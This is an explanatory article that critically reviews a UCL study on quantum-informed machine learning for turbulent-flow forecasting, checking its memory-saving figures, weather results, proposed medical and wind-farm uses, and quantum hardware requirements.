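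Wang and colleagues tested the read-out on priors of up to 16 qubits. The method uses two copies of the prior, so the largest needed 32 physical qubits. They used Garnet for up to 10 qubits per copy and IQM's 54-qubit Emerald chip for 12 to 16. The typical number of copy pairs stayed between about 100 and 1,600 and did not grow systematically with the size of the prior, which is what the theory predicts.

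At 16 qubits, the team reports that a single-copy method would need 1.3 million times as many measurements. That ratio is based on an existing method called classical shadows, for which the number of measurements grows as $3^n$. The proven minimum grows only as $2^n$, so the best single-copy method could need far fewer. An ordinary computer can still calculate a 16-qubit state exactly, and the team describes the test as a demonstration of scaling, not of a task beyond classical computers.

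To give the read-out a physical meaning, the team used the direction of the flow in the channel. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the directions at two places, their coherence is

$$C = \left|\left\langle e^{i(\theta_A-\theta_B)}\right\rangle\right|$$

The coherence is 1 if the angle between the two directions is always the same, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. When each direction is encoded in the phase of a qubit, X and Y measurements can detect the coherence but Z measurements cannot. The chips recovered large coherences to within the chosen tolerance of 0.2, but noise hid small ones.

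This shows that a non-Z measurement can correspond to a real property of a flow. But the coherence involves only two qubits, and the experimenter knows in advance which ones. Four combinations of X and Y measurements on single copies are enough to estimate it, and a classical program can average the formula over the snapshots. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to find a named physical quantity to which the proved separation applies.

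The forecasts in the follow-up use ordinary distributions and covariances instead. In the channel-flow experiment, the team compared no prior, a single-site prior, and one that also constrained pairs of points. This shows the value of adding a two-point statistic, but it doesn't show that the statistic had to come from a quantum circuit, because both priors did. With 32 bins at each point, the two-point target is a table of 1,024 numbers, which an ordinary computer can calculate directly by counting.

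The weather experiment predicts the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. The prior enters the loss through a covariance target, $\Sigma_Q$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda\left\lVert \hat{\Sigma}_t-\Sigma_Q\right\rVert_F^2$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}_t$ is the covariance of the recent forecast. The prior raised the anomaly correlation, a skill score of 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for one with no skill, by 10% to 39% at lead times of two to ten days. The 39% gain came at ten days, when the score rose only from 0.082 to 0.114, so neither forecast had much skill.

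A covariance is an average product of deviations from the mean, so it is easy to calculate from the weather records. In the hardware tests, the circuit's covariance target agreed with the data to within 0.4%, although the joint distribution the circuit learned had a correlation of 0.71 instead of the true 0.91. Wang and colleagues compared the weather forecasts with those of a Fourier neural operator, an adaptive version of that operator, and the same Koopman model without a prior. None of these used a covariance target calculated directly from the records, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement depended on the quantum source or only on the constraint.

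### Two standards for quantum advantage

Wang and colleagues define practical quantum advantage as requiring both a proved quantum–classical separation in a relevant resource and a mechanism that works in a scientifically useful setting. They count their theorem towards the first condition and their case studies towards the second. But the separation does not apply to the statistics that improve the forecasts, so the proved advantage does not explain the improvement. They accept that proving an advantage for the whole forecasting process would require either data from a quantum source or a theoretical link between the hard-to-read statistics and long-term stability.

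*The vast world of quantum advantage*, by Hsin-Yuan Huang, Soonwon Choi, Jarrod McClean and John Preskill, sets broader criteria: an ideal advantage is predictable, typical, robust, verifiable and useful. QIML does reasonably well on robustness, since a noisy chip produced a working prior, and its intended uses are practical. It does less well on predictability, which requires good reasons to expect that classical methods will not catch up, and on typicality, because the theorem's hard cases are specially constructed states. The evidence that the prior has to be quantum would be much stronger if the prior supplied a turbulence statistic that improved forecasts and that neither the training data nor a classical model could supply with similar resources.

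## How much memory was saved

UCL's claim that QIML needs hundreds of times less memory is about file sizes. Wang and colleagues compared the size of the simulation data with that of the trained quantum circuits. They don't report how much working memory QIML needs for training or forecasting.

### The published figures

| System | Simulation data | Stored circuits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 300 MB | 0.25 MB | About 1,200 to 1 |
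| Kolmogorov flow | 400 MB | 0.40 MB | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Channel flow | 500 MB | 2.3 MB | About 200 to 1 |

The preprint gives a ratio of 220 to 1 for channel flow, which is closer to 500 divided by 2.3. Its supplement also lists 2.0 MB, a ratio of 250 to 1, for circuits on the Garnet chip.

A stored circuit is a list of rotation angles with a little descriptive information. In double precision each angle takes 8 bytes, so the 120 angles of a Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit take 960 bytes. The paper's abstract describes a "kilobyte-scale" prior, which matches the size of a single circuit, while the table gives sizes for full sets of several hundred circuits or more.

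### Checking the sums

The supplement by Wang and colleagues contains the calculations behind these sizes, and they don't all agree with the published table.

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the team reduced each trajectory to 256 moments at 128 points. One trajectory then takes

$$256 \times 128 \times 8 = 262{,}144\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.25\ \text{MB}$$

and all 1,200 take 300 MB. With one circuit of about 1 kB for each trajectory, the circuits take 1.2 MB, and the ratio is 250 to 1. The 0.25 MB in the published table is the size of one trajectory, so it probably ended up in the wrong column. It is too small for 1,200 circuits, because it would leave less than two bytes for each angle.

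For Kolmogorov flow, the supplement compares a single trajectory at full resolution with 320 circuits, one for each snapshot. The trajectory takes 160 MB and the circuits take 0.44 MB, a ratio of about 360 to 1. The 400 MB in the published table matches a different quantity, the size of all 40 trajectories on the reduced grid of 64 by 64 points:

$$40 \times 320 \times 64 \times 64 \times 8 = 419{,}430{,}400\ \text{bytes}$$

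This is exactly 400 MB if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes, the convention that also gives 300 MB for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data. But 0.40 MB holds only about 320 circuits. At one circuit per snapshot, 40 trajectories would need 12,800 circuits, or about 18 MB, and the ratio would fall to about 23 to 1. The published ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be fair only if each circuit covered snapshots from all 40 trajectories.

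For channel flow, 595 snapshots of 192 by 192 points take about 170 MB for one velocity component and 500 MB for all three. The 595 circuit files, at 4.3 kB each, take 2.5 MB. The ratio is therefore about 68 to 1 for one component and 200 to 1 for all three. The 68 to 1 ratio is the better comparison because the prior describes only one number at each point, either a velocity component or the overall speed.

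The published version doesn't resolve these differences. Its table repeats the preprint's file sizes and changes only the channel-flow ratio. Its main text gives totals of 1.4 MB, 0.44 MB and 2.5 MB for the three sets of circuits, so the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuits now have three different reported sizes (0.25, 1.2 and 1.4 MB).

| System | Published ratio | Ratio from the supplement's sums | Likely reason for the difference |
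|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 1,200 to 1 | 250 to 1 | The size of one trajectory replaced the size of the circuits |
| Kolmogorov flow | 1,000 to 1 | 360 to 1 | Data from 40 trajectories, circuits for one |
| Channel flow | 200 to 1 | 200 to 1, or 68 to 1 | Three velocity components or one |

UCL's figure of "hundreds of times" reasonably describes the corrected ratios for the first two systems. For channel flow, the figure depends on counting velocity components that the prior doesn't describe separately.

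### How the choice of data changes the ratio

The three calculations also use different versions of the data. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky sum starts from the reduced dataset, while the other two start from snapshots at full resolution. Applying both choices to all three systems, with one velocity component and the supplement's file sizes, gives very different ratios:

| System | Reduced data | Full-resolution data |
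|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 250 to 1 | About 8,200 to 1 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 23 to 1 | 360 to 1 |
| Channel flow | 8 to 1 | 68 to 1 |

The forecasting network for the two fluid flows trains on the 64 by 64 grid, so the ratios of 23 and 8 describe the data it uses. Converting those snapshots to single precision, which the network uses anyway, would halve their size again.

A finer simulation would raise every ratio without improving the prior. For example, doubling the number of grid points in both directions would make each snapshot four times as large, but a circuit with the same number of angles would take up no more space than before.

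The number of circuits matters even more. If the team combined its circuits into a single prior for each system, as the released code suggests for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, then one list of probabilities summarises the whole 300 MB. A single circuit of 1 kB would be about 300,000 times smaller than the data. That ratio is higher than the published one, but any brief summary of a large dataset has a high ratio. The average velocity, for example, is one 8-byte number, almost 40 million times smaller than the data.

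### What the saving does not cover

The snapshots can't be recovered from the prior, even approximately, so it isn't a compressed version of them in the usual sense. A velocity histogram doesn't record where or when each velocity occurred. Even a location map trained on one channel-flow snapshot could give at best a blurred picture of the relative speeds, since the circuit has only 240 angles for 36,864 grid points.

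The forecasting network compresses whole snapshots by only 8 to 1, from 4,096 values to 512, and recovering them also requires the trained network.

The network still learns from pairs of snapshots during training, so the prior doesn't replace them. The README for Wang and colleagues' code lists both a flow dataset and a prior file as inputs for each QIML training script. QIML therefore needs slightly more storage during training than the plain Koopman model.

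Forecasting needs only a starting snapshot and the network's 4,534,872 parameters, which take

$$4{,}534{,}872 \times 4 \approx 18.1\ \text{million bytes}$$

in single precision. This is about seven times the size of the full set of channel-flow circuits.

Training needs more working memory. The team trained the network with the Adam optimiser, which keeps a gradient and two running averages for every parameter. Together with the parameters, these take about 73 MB. The computer also has to hold a batch of snapshots and the intermediate results of each layer.

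| Stage | Plain Koopman model | QIML |
|---|---|---|
| Files needed for training | Snapshots | Snapshots and prior |
| Parameters and optimiser during training | 73 MB | 73 MB |
| Extra working memory for the prior | None | The prior and its loss terms |
| Network needed for forecasting | 18 MB | 18 MB |

Calculating the maximum mean discrepancy could take substantial extra working memory. If the code stored the similarity of every pair of 32,768 bins, that table alone would take 4.3 GB in single precision, compared with 0.26 MB for 256 bins. Either table would increase memory use, but would fit on the 80 GB graphics processor the team used for training.

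QIML does need less memory for forecasting than UCL's larger neural operators, but the plain Koopman model shares that advantage.

### The circuit against a plain table

The fairest test of the circuit's memory advantage compares it with another way to store the same distribution. The simplest is a table with one probability for each bin. If there are $B$ bins and the circuit has $P$ angles, and each number takes 8 bytes, then

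$$\frac{\text{size of table}}{\text{size of circuit}} = \frac{8B}{8P} = \frac{B}{P}$$

| Prior | Bins | Plain table | Circuit angles | Circuit | Table relative to circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel flow, Garnet | 256 | 2,048 bytes | 240 | 1,920 bytes | 1.07 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 1,024 | 8,192 bytes | 180 | 1,440 bytes | 5.7 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 1,024 | 8,192 bytes | 120 | 960 bytes | 8.5 |
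| Channel flow, emulator | 32,768 | 262,144 bytes | 240 | 1,920 bytes | 137 |

These sizes leave out descriptive information. If the emulated channel-flow circuit has 300 angles, as one table in the supplement suggests, its ratio is 109.

On the real quantum processor, the circuit saves 128 bytes compared with a table, but the descriptive information in the files takes up more space than that. According to the supplement, a set of 595 Garnet circuits takes 2.0 MB, or about 3.5 kB per circuit. The same number of plain tables would take 1.2 MB.

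The angles also may not be enough to reproduce the Garnet prior. Gate errors change the chip's output distribution, and the correction for misread qubits depends on the chip's calibration at the time. An ideal emulator with the same 240 angles would give a somewhat different result, and the same chip could too after recalibration. To preserve the prior used to train the network, the team has to keep the measured probabilities, which already form an ordinary table of numbers.

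The released code appears to do this. The channel-flow script loads an array of saved numbers from a file whose name contains "iqm" and "32768". If 32768 is the length of the array, the file takes 262 kB in double precision, more than 100 times the size of the angles. That length would also conflict with the 256 bins reported for the hardware experiment.

The emulated channel-flow prior is the best case for the circuit, but a table with 32,768 entries is a wasteful way to describe a velocity distribution. The table is eight times as large as a 64 by 64 snapshot in double precision, so keeping the original data would take less memory for a single snapshot. Neighbouring bins in a smooth distribution also have nearly the same probability, so storing each one separately adds little.

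Ordinary formulas can exploit this smoothness too. A sum of 20 bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight, has 60 parameters, takes 480 bytes and can give a probability for any number of bins. Nobody has tested whether it would be accurate enough, but it is a closer comparison for a 240-angle circuit than a table with 32,768 entries is. The Garnet experiment suggests that the network doesn't need such fine detail, since a prior with 256 bins was enough to keep the channel flow moving.

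### The estimate for a classical network

Wang and colleagues instead compare their circuit with a fully connected neural network, which they estimate would need about 250,000 parameters for a distribution over 1,024 points. In double precision, those parameters would take up 2 MB.

They don't give the sizes of its layers, but a network with 1,024 inputs, 122 hidden units and 1,024 outputs would have

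$$1{,}024 \times 122 + 122 \times 1{,}024 \approx 250{,}000$$

connections. A network like this can turn many different input lists into different output lists. The prior is one fixed list and has no input, so it doesn't need this ability. A plain table of 1,024 probabilities takes 8,192 bytes, about 244 times less than the estimated network.

Most of the claimed memory advantage comes from the choice of what to compare the circuit with. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit has about 2,100 times fewer parameters than the estimated network, but only 8.5 times fewer parameters than a table has entries.

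The memory comparison with the large autoencoder has the same problem. Its 124,418 parameters take about 1 MB in double precision, but the team needed them only to make the prior and could delete them once the autoencoder had produced the list of probabilities.

### Larger distributions

The circuit's memory savings could grow for distributions with many more outcomes. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues consider a geophysical grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, which would need at least 20 qubits and an estimated 50 to 100 layers. With three angles per qubit in each layer, the circuit would have 3,000 to 6,000 angles, which would take 24 to 48 kB to store. A table with one number for each grid point would take 8.4 MB, or 175 to 350 times as much.

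This saving depends on whether a circuit of that size can represent the map accurately, which the team has not tested. The team estimates that two-qubit gates would need to be more than 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.29% on Garnet.

Tables grow even faster for the multi-point priors in the June 2026 follow-up by Wang and colleagues. A full table for eight points with 32 bins each takes 8.8 terabytes, while a 40-qubit circuit might need only a few thousand angles.

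However, almost all of that table would be empty. If the statistics come from 595 snapshots on a 64 by 64 grid, and each grid point provides one group of eight values, there are at most 2.4 million observed combinations. An ordinary list of them, at 5 bytes each, takes about 12 MB. A circuit could still be smaller than this list by a factor of hundreds or thousands, rather than hundreds of millions.

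Constraints on more than two points also barely improved the channel-flow model in the follow-up. A table for a pair of points with 32 bins each takes only 8 kB.

### Sending priors instead of data

Wang and colleagues propose that computers could exchange priors instead of raw datasets, which can reach "hundreds of gigabytes or more". In one version, a central quantum processor would train a "master" prior and send its parameters to many remote systems.

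The usefulness of sending the prior to another computer depends on what that computer already has. If it has the full dataset, it can calculate the histogram itself in a single pass. If it has no flow data, the prior doesn't help it train a network, because it contains no examples of one snapshot following another. If it only has to make forecasts, it needs the trained network, not the prior.

The proposal makes most sense for a computer with only a short local record of a flow. Such a record shows how the flow changes from one step to the next, but it may contain few extreme velocities. A prior calculated elsewhere from a long record could show how common those velocities should be. Wang and colleagues leave the use of sparse data as a question for future work, but they call their results promising because the circuits learned from only part of the available data. That is evidence about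 how much data the circuits need, but the researchers don't report training the forecasting network on a much smaller record.

A direct test would be to train the network on, say, a tenth of the snapshots, with a prior from the full record. It would need two controls, one without a prior and one with a plain histogram of the full record.

The circuit would add very little to the saving in transfer time. The table shows how long each item would take over a connection of 100 megabits per second, ignoring delays in starting the transfer:

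| Item | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-flow data, three velocity components | 500 MB | 40 seconds |
| Trained forecasting network | 18 MB | 1.5 seconds |
| Table with 32,768 bins | 262 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| Table with 256 bins | 2,048 bytes | 0.0002 seconds |
| Circuit with 240 angles | 1,920 bytes | 0.0002 seconds |

Nearly all of the saving comes from sending a summary of the data. Replacing even the largest table with a circuit saves only another fiftieth of a second. Transferring a 300 GB dataset would take almost seven hours, but the tables and the circuit would be no larger than before.

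Sending the circuit would also make the receiver's task slightly harder, because the receiver would need the exact layout of the circuit and an emulator or quantum processor to turn the angles back into probabilities. A table already contains the probabilities, so the receiver needs only the range of velocities that each bin covers to use it.

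## Proposed uses in climate, wind farms and blood flow

UCL suggested in its announcement that QIML could help forecast the climate, design wind farms and model blood flow. The April study didn't test any of these uses. In June 2026, Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the team had so far validated the method on its three benchmark systems.

In the paper, Wang and colleagues name data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as their next target, followed by industrial turbulence. They also propose supplying turbulent inflow to engineering simulations. Wind-farm designers could use such inflow, but Wang and colleagues don't mention wind farms or blood flow in the main text.

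| Use | What QIML would predict | Closest published test of QIML |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Long-run weather statistics | Ten-day forecasts of one weather variable |
| Wind farms | Turbulent wind entering a simulation | Cross-sections of a channel flow |
| Blood flow | Speed and pressure in a patient's vessels | None |

Coveney also mentioned aircraft design and nuclear fusion to Highfield, and he told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre about differences between biological cells. He didn't describe a specific prediction task for any of them.

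### Weather and climate

QIML looks better suited to climate projection than to weather forecasting because it trains a network to keep the right long-run statistics. Climate projections estimate statistics decades ahead, such as how often a region will have a heatwave, whereas a weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and follows it for up to about two weeks.

Climate scientists mainly use physics-based programs that divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. Simulating decades in steps of minutes takes a lot of supercomputer time. A fast predictor that stayed stable would allow many more simulations, which would help most in studying rare events. For example, researchers need to simulate a thousand years to see about ten once-in-a-century floods.

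Learned models were well established in weather forecasting by 2026. ECMWF has run one, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 2025. Ahmed, Qazi and Magri (2026), in *Quantum-inspired machine learning for efficient and reliable weather forecasting*, describe such models as skilful at medium range but often extremely large. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that AI struggles with extreme events that have no precedent in its training data.

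A prior learned from past weather may not fix this weakness and could make it worse. The prior assigns almost no probability to an unprecedented heatwave, so the Kullback–Leibler term penalises predictions that contain one.

Wang and colleagues first used weather data in the June 2026 follow-up. The data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. They trained the network on data from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on 2016 and 2017. The grid points were 1.5 degrees apart, or about 167 km at the equator. The network predicted the height of a pressure surface one day ahead, then repeated the step to forecast up to ten days ahead.

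The prior improved the anomaly correlation and cut the plain Koopman model's typical error at two days by about 13%. QIML also beat both neural operators at every lead time beyond one day. But its anomaly correlation at ten days was 0.114, far below the 0.6 that forecasters usually treat as the minimum for a useful forecast. FengWu, a learned model from 2023, stayed above 0.6 for more than ten days.

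Wang and colleagues left FengWu, GraphCast and similar models out of the comparison because they use finer grids and more variables. This is reasonable for testing the effect of a prior, but it leaves open whether a prior would improve a competitive weather model. IQM links the follow-up to severe-weather warnings and the management of energy grids. The experiment tested neither, and a grid with points 167 km apart is too coarse to show a thunderstorm.

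The version of the follow-up titled *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage* also reports a control that uses a covariance target from a classical source. The comparison with neural operators has no such control. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the statistical constraint itself, which weakens the case that better weather forecasts need a quantum source for the target.

They also tested which statistics help. One experiment compared using the covariance between two places with using their full joint distribution. Another added a constraint on planetary waves, the large north–south bends in the winds around the globe. This constraint controls how waves with five crests line up in two neighbouring bands of latitude.

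| Experiment | Constraint | Anomaly correlation at six days |
|---|---|---|
| Short training, one run | None | 0.3177 |
| | Covariance | 0.3255 |
| | Complete joint distribution | 0.3294 |
| Continued training from a shared starting point | None | 0.2595 |
| | Covariance | 0.2694 |
| | Wave alignment | 0.2740 |
| | Covariance and wave alignment | 0.2817 |

The two experiments used different training, so scores are comparable only within each experiment. Wave alignment helped more than covariance at six days, and the two together helped most. The team calculated the target for wave alignment directly from the training records and applied it on an ordinary computer. The gain from wave alignment therefore didn't depend on a quantum prior, although a quantum measurement could in principle estimate the same kind of statistic.

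### Statistics that change as the climate warms

A system's long-run statistics stay fixed only if the rules governing it do. Rising greenhouse gas concentrations change those rules for the climate, so a prior based on past decades does not match the current climate.

Suppose that daily temperatures at one place follow a bell curve, and that warming raises their average by $d$ standard deviations without changing the spread. If the prior describes the old climate, a perfect forecast of the new one has a Kullback–Leibler penalty of

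$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

| Rise in the average | Penalty for a correct forecast | Days above the old two-standard-deviation mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 6.7% |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 15.9% |

A rise of one standard deviation in average temperature makes very hot days about seven times as common. A forecast that correctly predicts this rise receives a larger penalty than one with the right average but only half the right spread, whose penalty is 0.32. The prior acts only during training, but the trained network could still bias its projections towards the old climate.

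A covariance target avoids part of the problem, because adding the same amount to every temperature leaves the covariance unchanged. The target would still be wrong if warming changed how much temperatures vary or how strongly distant places vary together.

Another approach is to let the prior depend on the state of the climate. Zhou and colleagues built a prior that does something similar for simpler systems. In all three of their coverage studies, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true statistics stayed below 0.005 at every new setting. One set of weights shared across 101 Lorenz-63 settings was 84.7% smaller than a set of separate UCL-style circuits, one for each setting.

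For climate, the setting could be the concentration of carbon dioxide. Climate projections go beyond the training range, but Zhou and colleagues tested only settings within it. Carbon dioxide rose from roughly 340 to 400 parts per million over the ERA5 training period and has since passed 420. Physics-based climate models could supply examples at higher concentrations, although their errors would then carry over into the prior.

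### Wind farms

The channel-flow experiment is the closest the team has come to a wind-farm application. Turbines slow the air behind them, and turbulence gradually mixes faster air back into these wakes. This mixing affects how much power the turbines downwind produce and how much strain their blades withstand.

Engineers use simple wake formulas to compare many wind farm layouts. For more detail, they can run a large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large eddies and approximates the small ones. This simulation needs realistic turbulence at its inlet, which a stable predictor could supply without a separate driver simulation.

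Wang and colleagues suggest using QIML where an engineering simulation changes from one level of detail to another. Far from the area of interest, a program that needs less computing power calculates only the average flow, so it supplies no eddies to the large-eddy simulation. For a wind farm, this program could cover the surrounding countryside, and QIML could add eddies where the detailed region begins. Xue had already worked on a classical turbulence generator for this kind of boundary in a 2022 paper with Hua-Dong Yao and Lars Davidson.

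A frozen inflow would affect estimates of power as well as the wakes. The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. If $\bar v$ is the average speed and $v'$ a symmetrical fluctuation around it, then

$$\langle(\bar v+v')^3\rangle = \bar v^3\left(1+3\,\frac{\langle v'^2\rangle}{\bar v^2}\right)$$

Turbulent wind whose speed fluctuates by 10% carries 3% more power than steady wind of the same average speed. Losing the mixing in turbine wakes would probably matter more than this difference.

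The atmosphere is far more turbulent than the test channel. With typical values for the lowest kilometre of air, a friction velocity of 0.3 metres per second and a viscosity of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ square metres per second, the friction Reynolds number is

$$Re_\tau = \frac{0.3 \times 1{,}000}{1.5\times10^{-5}} = 2\times10^7$$

This is about 110,000 times the channel's value of 180. An inlet for a large-eddy simulation needs only the larger eddies, so the gap is less serious than it looks. If a grid had 64 cells over a height of one kilometre, each cell would be about 16 metres high, and a rotor 150 metres across would span nine or ten of them. But the UCL experiment provides little evidence about whether the predictor would work there.

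Real wind also changes in ways that the channel flow doesn't. Sunlight heats the ground and strengthens turbulence by day, while cool, stable air can suppress it at night. Wind direction varies with height, and hills and forests create eddies. One velocity histogram could not describe all these conditions, so the system would need a different prior for each type of weather or a single prior that adapts to it.

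The time saved is also uncertain, because the paper and its supplement give no forecasting times for QIML. Fukami and colleagues' classical network was about 180 times as fast as a driver simulation, but the main simulation still has to run. If the driver accounts for a third of the total computing time, even an instantaneous replacement can save at most a third.

A useful next test would be to feed QIML's predictions into a large-eddy simulation of a single turbine and compare the resulting wake with that produced using a conventional driver. QIML would first have to predict all three velocity components.

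### Blood flow

Xue told IQM that the team wants to predict blood flow fast enough to guide treatment. He said the most accurate simulations can take up to 24 hours even on the fastest supercomputer, which is far too slow during a stroke. A fast predictor could show how blood would move through a patient's arteries, and perhaps how a treatment would change that flow.

Coveney's group developed HemeLB, a conventional blood-flow simulator that uses the lattice Boltzmann method, the same general method that produced the channel-flow data. It needs the shape of the patient's vessels from a scan and a description of the blood entering and leaving them.

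*Explainable quantum-compressed machine learning for complex fluid flows* (July 2026) describes a more realistic test. It uses HemeLB to simulate blood flow in a patient's thoracic aorta with a narrowing that reduces the diameter by 40%. There are 20 runs of five heartbeats each, at a resolution of 0.1 millimetres. The learned models then forecast a block of future snapshots from a block of past ones. Their quantum component is part of the compressed representation of the flow, so this doesn't test QIML's approach of using a quantum prior as a training target.

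The test checks the shape of the pressure curve over a heartbeat, the distribution of energy among eddies of different sizes, and the drop in pressure across the narrowing. Doctors use the pressure drop to judge how severe a narrowing is. Reducing the diameter by 40% leaves 36% of the area, so blood has to move about 2.8 times as fast to get through. The jet in the simulation reaches about 1.8 metres per second, which implies about 0.65 upstream. Ignoring friction and the acceleration of the blood over time, the pressure drop is roughly

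$$\Delta p = \tfrac12\rho\,(v_2^2-v_1^2) = \tfrac12 \times 1{,}060 \times (1.8^2-0.65^2) \approx 1{,}500\ \text{pascals}$$

or 11 millimetres of mercury. Here $\rho$ is the density of blood, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds before and inside the narrowing. Because the speeds are squared, a forecast in which both are 10% too low would underestimate the drop by 19%. An overly smooth prediction could therefore make a narrowing look less serious than it is.

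Pulsing flow creates a particular problem for QIML. Its published training algorithm compares the velocity distribution of one predicted snapshot with a fixed prior, but the correct distribution changes throughout each heartbeat. Suppose that all the blood moves fast for a third of the beat and slowly for the rest. A prior for the whole beat would give the fast bin a probability of one third and the slow bin two thirds:

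| Predicted snapshot | Kullback–Leibler penalty |
|---|---|
| All fast, correct during the fast phase | $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ |
| All slow, correct during the slow phase | $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ |
| One third fast and two thirds slow, never correct | 0 |

The prior would favour a constant mixture that never occurs. The team could avoid this by using a separate prior for each phase of the heartbeat or by comparing distributions over complete heartbeats. The sliding window in its weather experiment is a step towards the second solution.

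It is also unclear how much a method for chaotic flow would help with stroke. In a brain artery 3 millimetres wide, with blood moving at 0.6 metres per second and a typical viscosity of $3.3\times10^{-6}$ square metres per second, the Reynolds number is about 550. Flow in a straight pipe usually becomes turbulent only above about 2,000. Healthy brain arteries therefore mostly have smooth, pulsing flow, so long-run chaotic statistics are less relevant to them. The narrowed aorta is a better match. Its Reynolds number is about 8,000 if the throat is 15 millimetres wide, so, unlike the atmosphere, it isn't vastly more turbulent than UCL's channel.

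Differences between patients are probably the largest obstacle. If the predictor needs a detailed simulation of the patient before it can train, it doesn't avoid the 24-hour delay. To avoid it, the predictor would have to train on data from many people in advance and then work on vessels that weren't in its training data. The published QIML network has no input for the shape of a vessel and uses a square grid of 4,096 points. At a resolution of 0.1 millimetres, a section of aorta 25 millimetres wide and 20 centimetres long would need about 98 million points.

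Wang and colleagues suggest that one "universal" prior might guide models of several systems with similar statistics, but they haven't tested the idea. If it worked across patients, doctors wouldn't need a new prior for each person. However, a prior from healthy vessels could steer the network away from the unusual flow caused by disease.

Classical methods for modeling blood flow are also advancing. *Accelerated Patient-Specific Hemodynamic Simulations with Hybrid Physics-Based Neural Surrogates* (2026) combines neural networks with physics-based models of individual patients. *Localizing and quantifying cerebral arterial stenosis from sparse velocity waveforms* (2026) uses a neural operator to estimate where a brain artery has narrowed and by how much. This requires only a few velocity measurements, but the patient's anatomy and physiological conditions must be known. For some medical decisions,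 this estimate may be more useful than a forecast of the whole flow.

### How large a quantum computer the plans require

The team has published several estimates of the hardware that larger problems would need:

| Estimate | Qubits | Circuit layers | Two-qubit gate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April paper, near-term plan | About 50 | Under 20 | Not stated |
| Supplement, 1,024 by 1,024 geophysical grid | 30 to 50 | 50 to 100 | Above 99.9% |
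| Wang's interview with IQM, weather | 30 to 50 | Not stated | "High-fidelity" |
| June follow-up, weather statistics for two or three places | 20 to 30 | Not stated | About 99.9% |

The supplement's grid has 1,048,576 points, about as many as ERA5's full 1,440 by 721 grid. Twenty qubits provide one readout for each point, and Wang and colleagues add more for other features of the flow. The follow-up's range covers two copies of a smaller prior.

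The first two estimates conflict on circuit depth. In the main text, the team keeps the circuit under 20 layers so that it can finish before the qubits lose their quantum state. In the supplement, the team expects that capturing patterns of many sizes on the large grid will take at least 50 layers.

Garnet's two-qubit gates have a median accuracy of 99.29%, so they fail about seven times as often as gates with 99.9% accuracy. These errors matter even in a small circuit. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues trained a 10-qubit, five-layer circuit on weather data in which two places had a correlation of 0.963. A noiseless emulator reproduced that correlation, but Garnet gave 0.66 ± 0.088.

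The gate-error estimate used for the channel-flow circuit gives a similar result here, with 45 two-qubit gates and a 73% chance of an error-free run. If every error destroys the correlation completely, the expected value is $0.73 \times 0.963 \approx 0.70$. The same calculation for the larger circuits gives much lower chances of an error-free run:

| Circuit | Two-qubit gates | Error-free runs at 99.29% | Error-free runs at 99.9% |
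|---|---|---|---|
| 10 qubits, 5 layers | 45 | 73% | 96% |
| 50 qubits, 20 layers | 980 | 0.09% | 38% |
| 30 qubits, 50 layers | 1,450 | 0.003% | 23% |
| 50 qubits, 100 layers | 4,900 | About $7\times10^{-14}$% | 0.7% |

Error correction in software can recover some of the lost signal and usually requires more measurements. But even a gate accuracy of 99.9% looks too low for the largest circuit. At 99.99%, the circuit would finish without a gate error about 61% of the time.

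Another difficulty is the number of measurements needed. With 20,000 shots, a 20-qubit circuit would average one result for every 52 possible readouts. Matching the April circuits' average of about 20 results per readout would take 21 million shots. An emulator could calculate the probabilities directly, because the state of 20 qubits fits in 17 megabytes.

These requirements also depend on what the prior represents. A map of locations needs more qubits as the grid becomes finer, but a velocity histogram doesn't. If the April priors are histograms, as the evidence suggests, the same 10 qubits could describe one variable on a grid of any size.

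In the roadmap's next stage, the quantum circuit and the neural network would be trained together instead of one after the other. This could tailor the prior to the forecasts, but the quantum computer would have to run throughout training, so QIML would lose the one-off quantum step that makes it practical on today's machines. A later stage would replace more of the classical model with quantum circuits and use analogue quantum simulations to check the results.

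The follow-up gives little reason to expect that a larger prior alone would improve forecasts. Its weather prior needed only 10 qubits and 170 angles, and using the full joint distribution instead of the covariance raised the six-day correlation by just 0.004. To justify 50 qubits, the team would have to find a more complex statistic that improves predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at extreme events, sudden bursts of turbulence and rare transitions, where averages and covariances are less likely to be enough.
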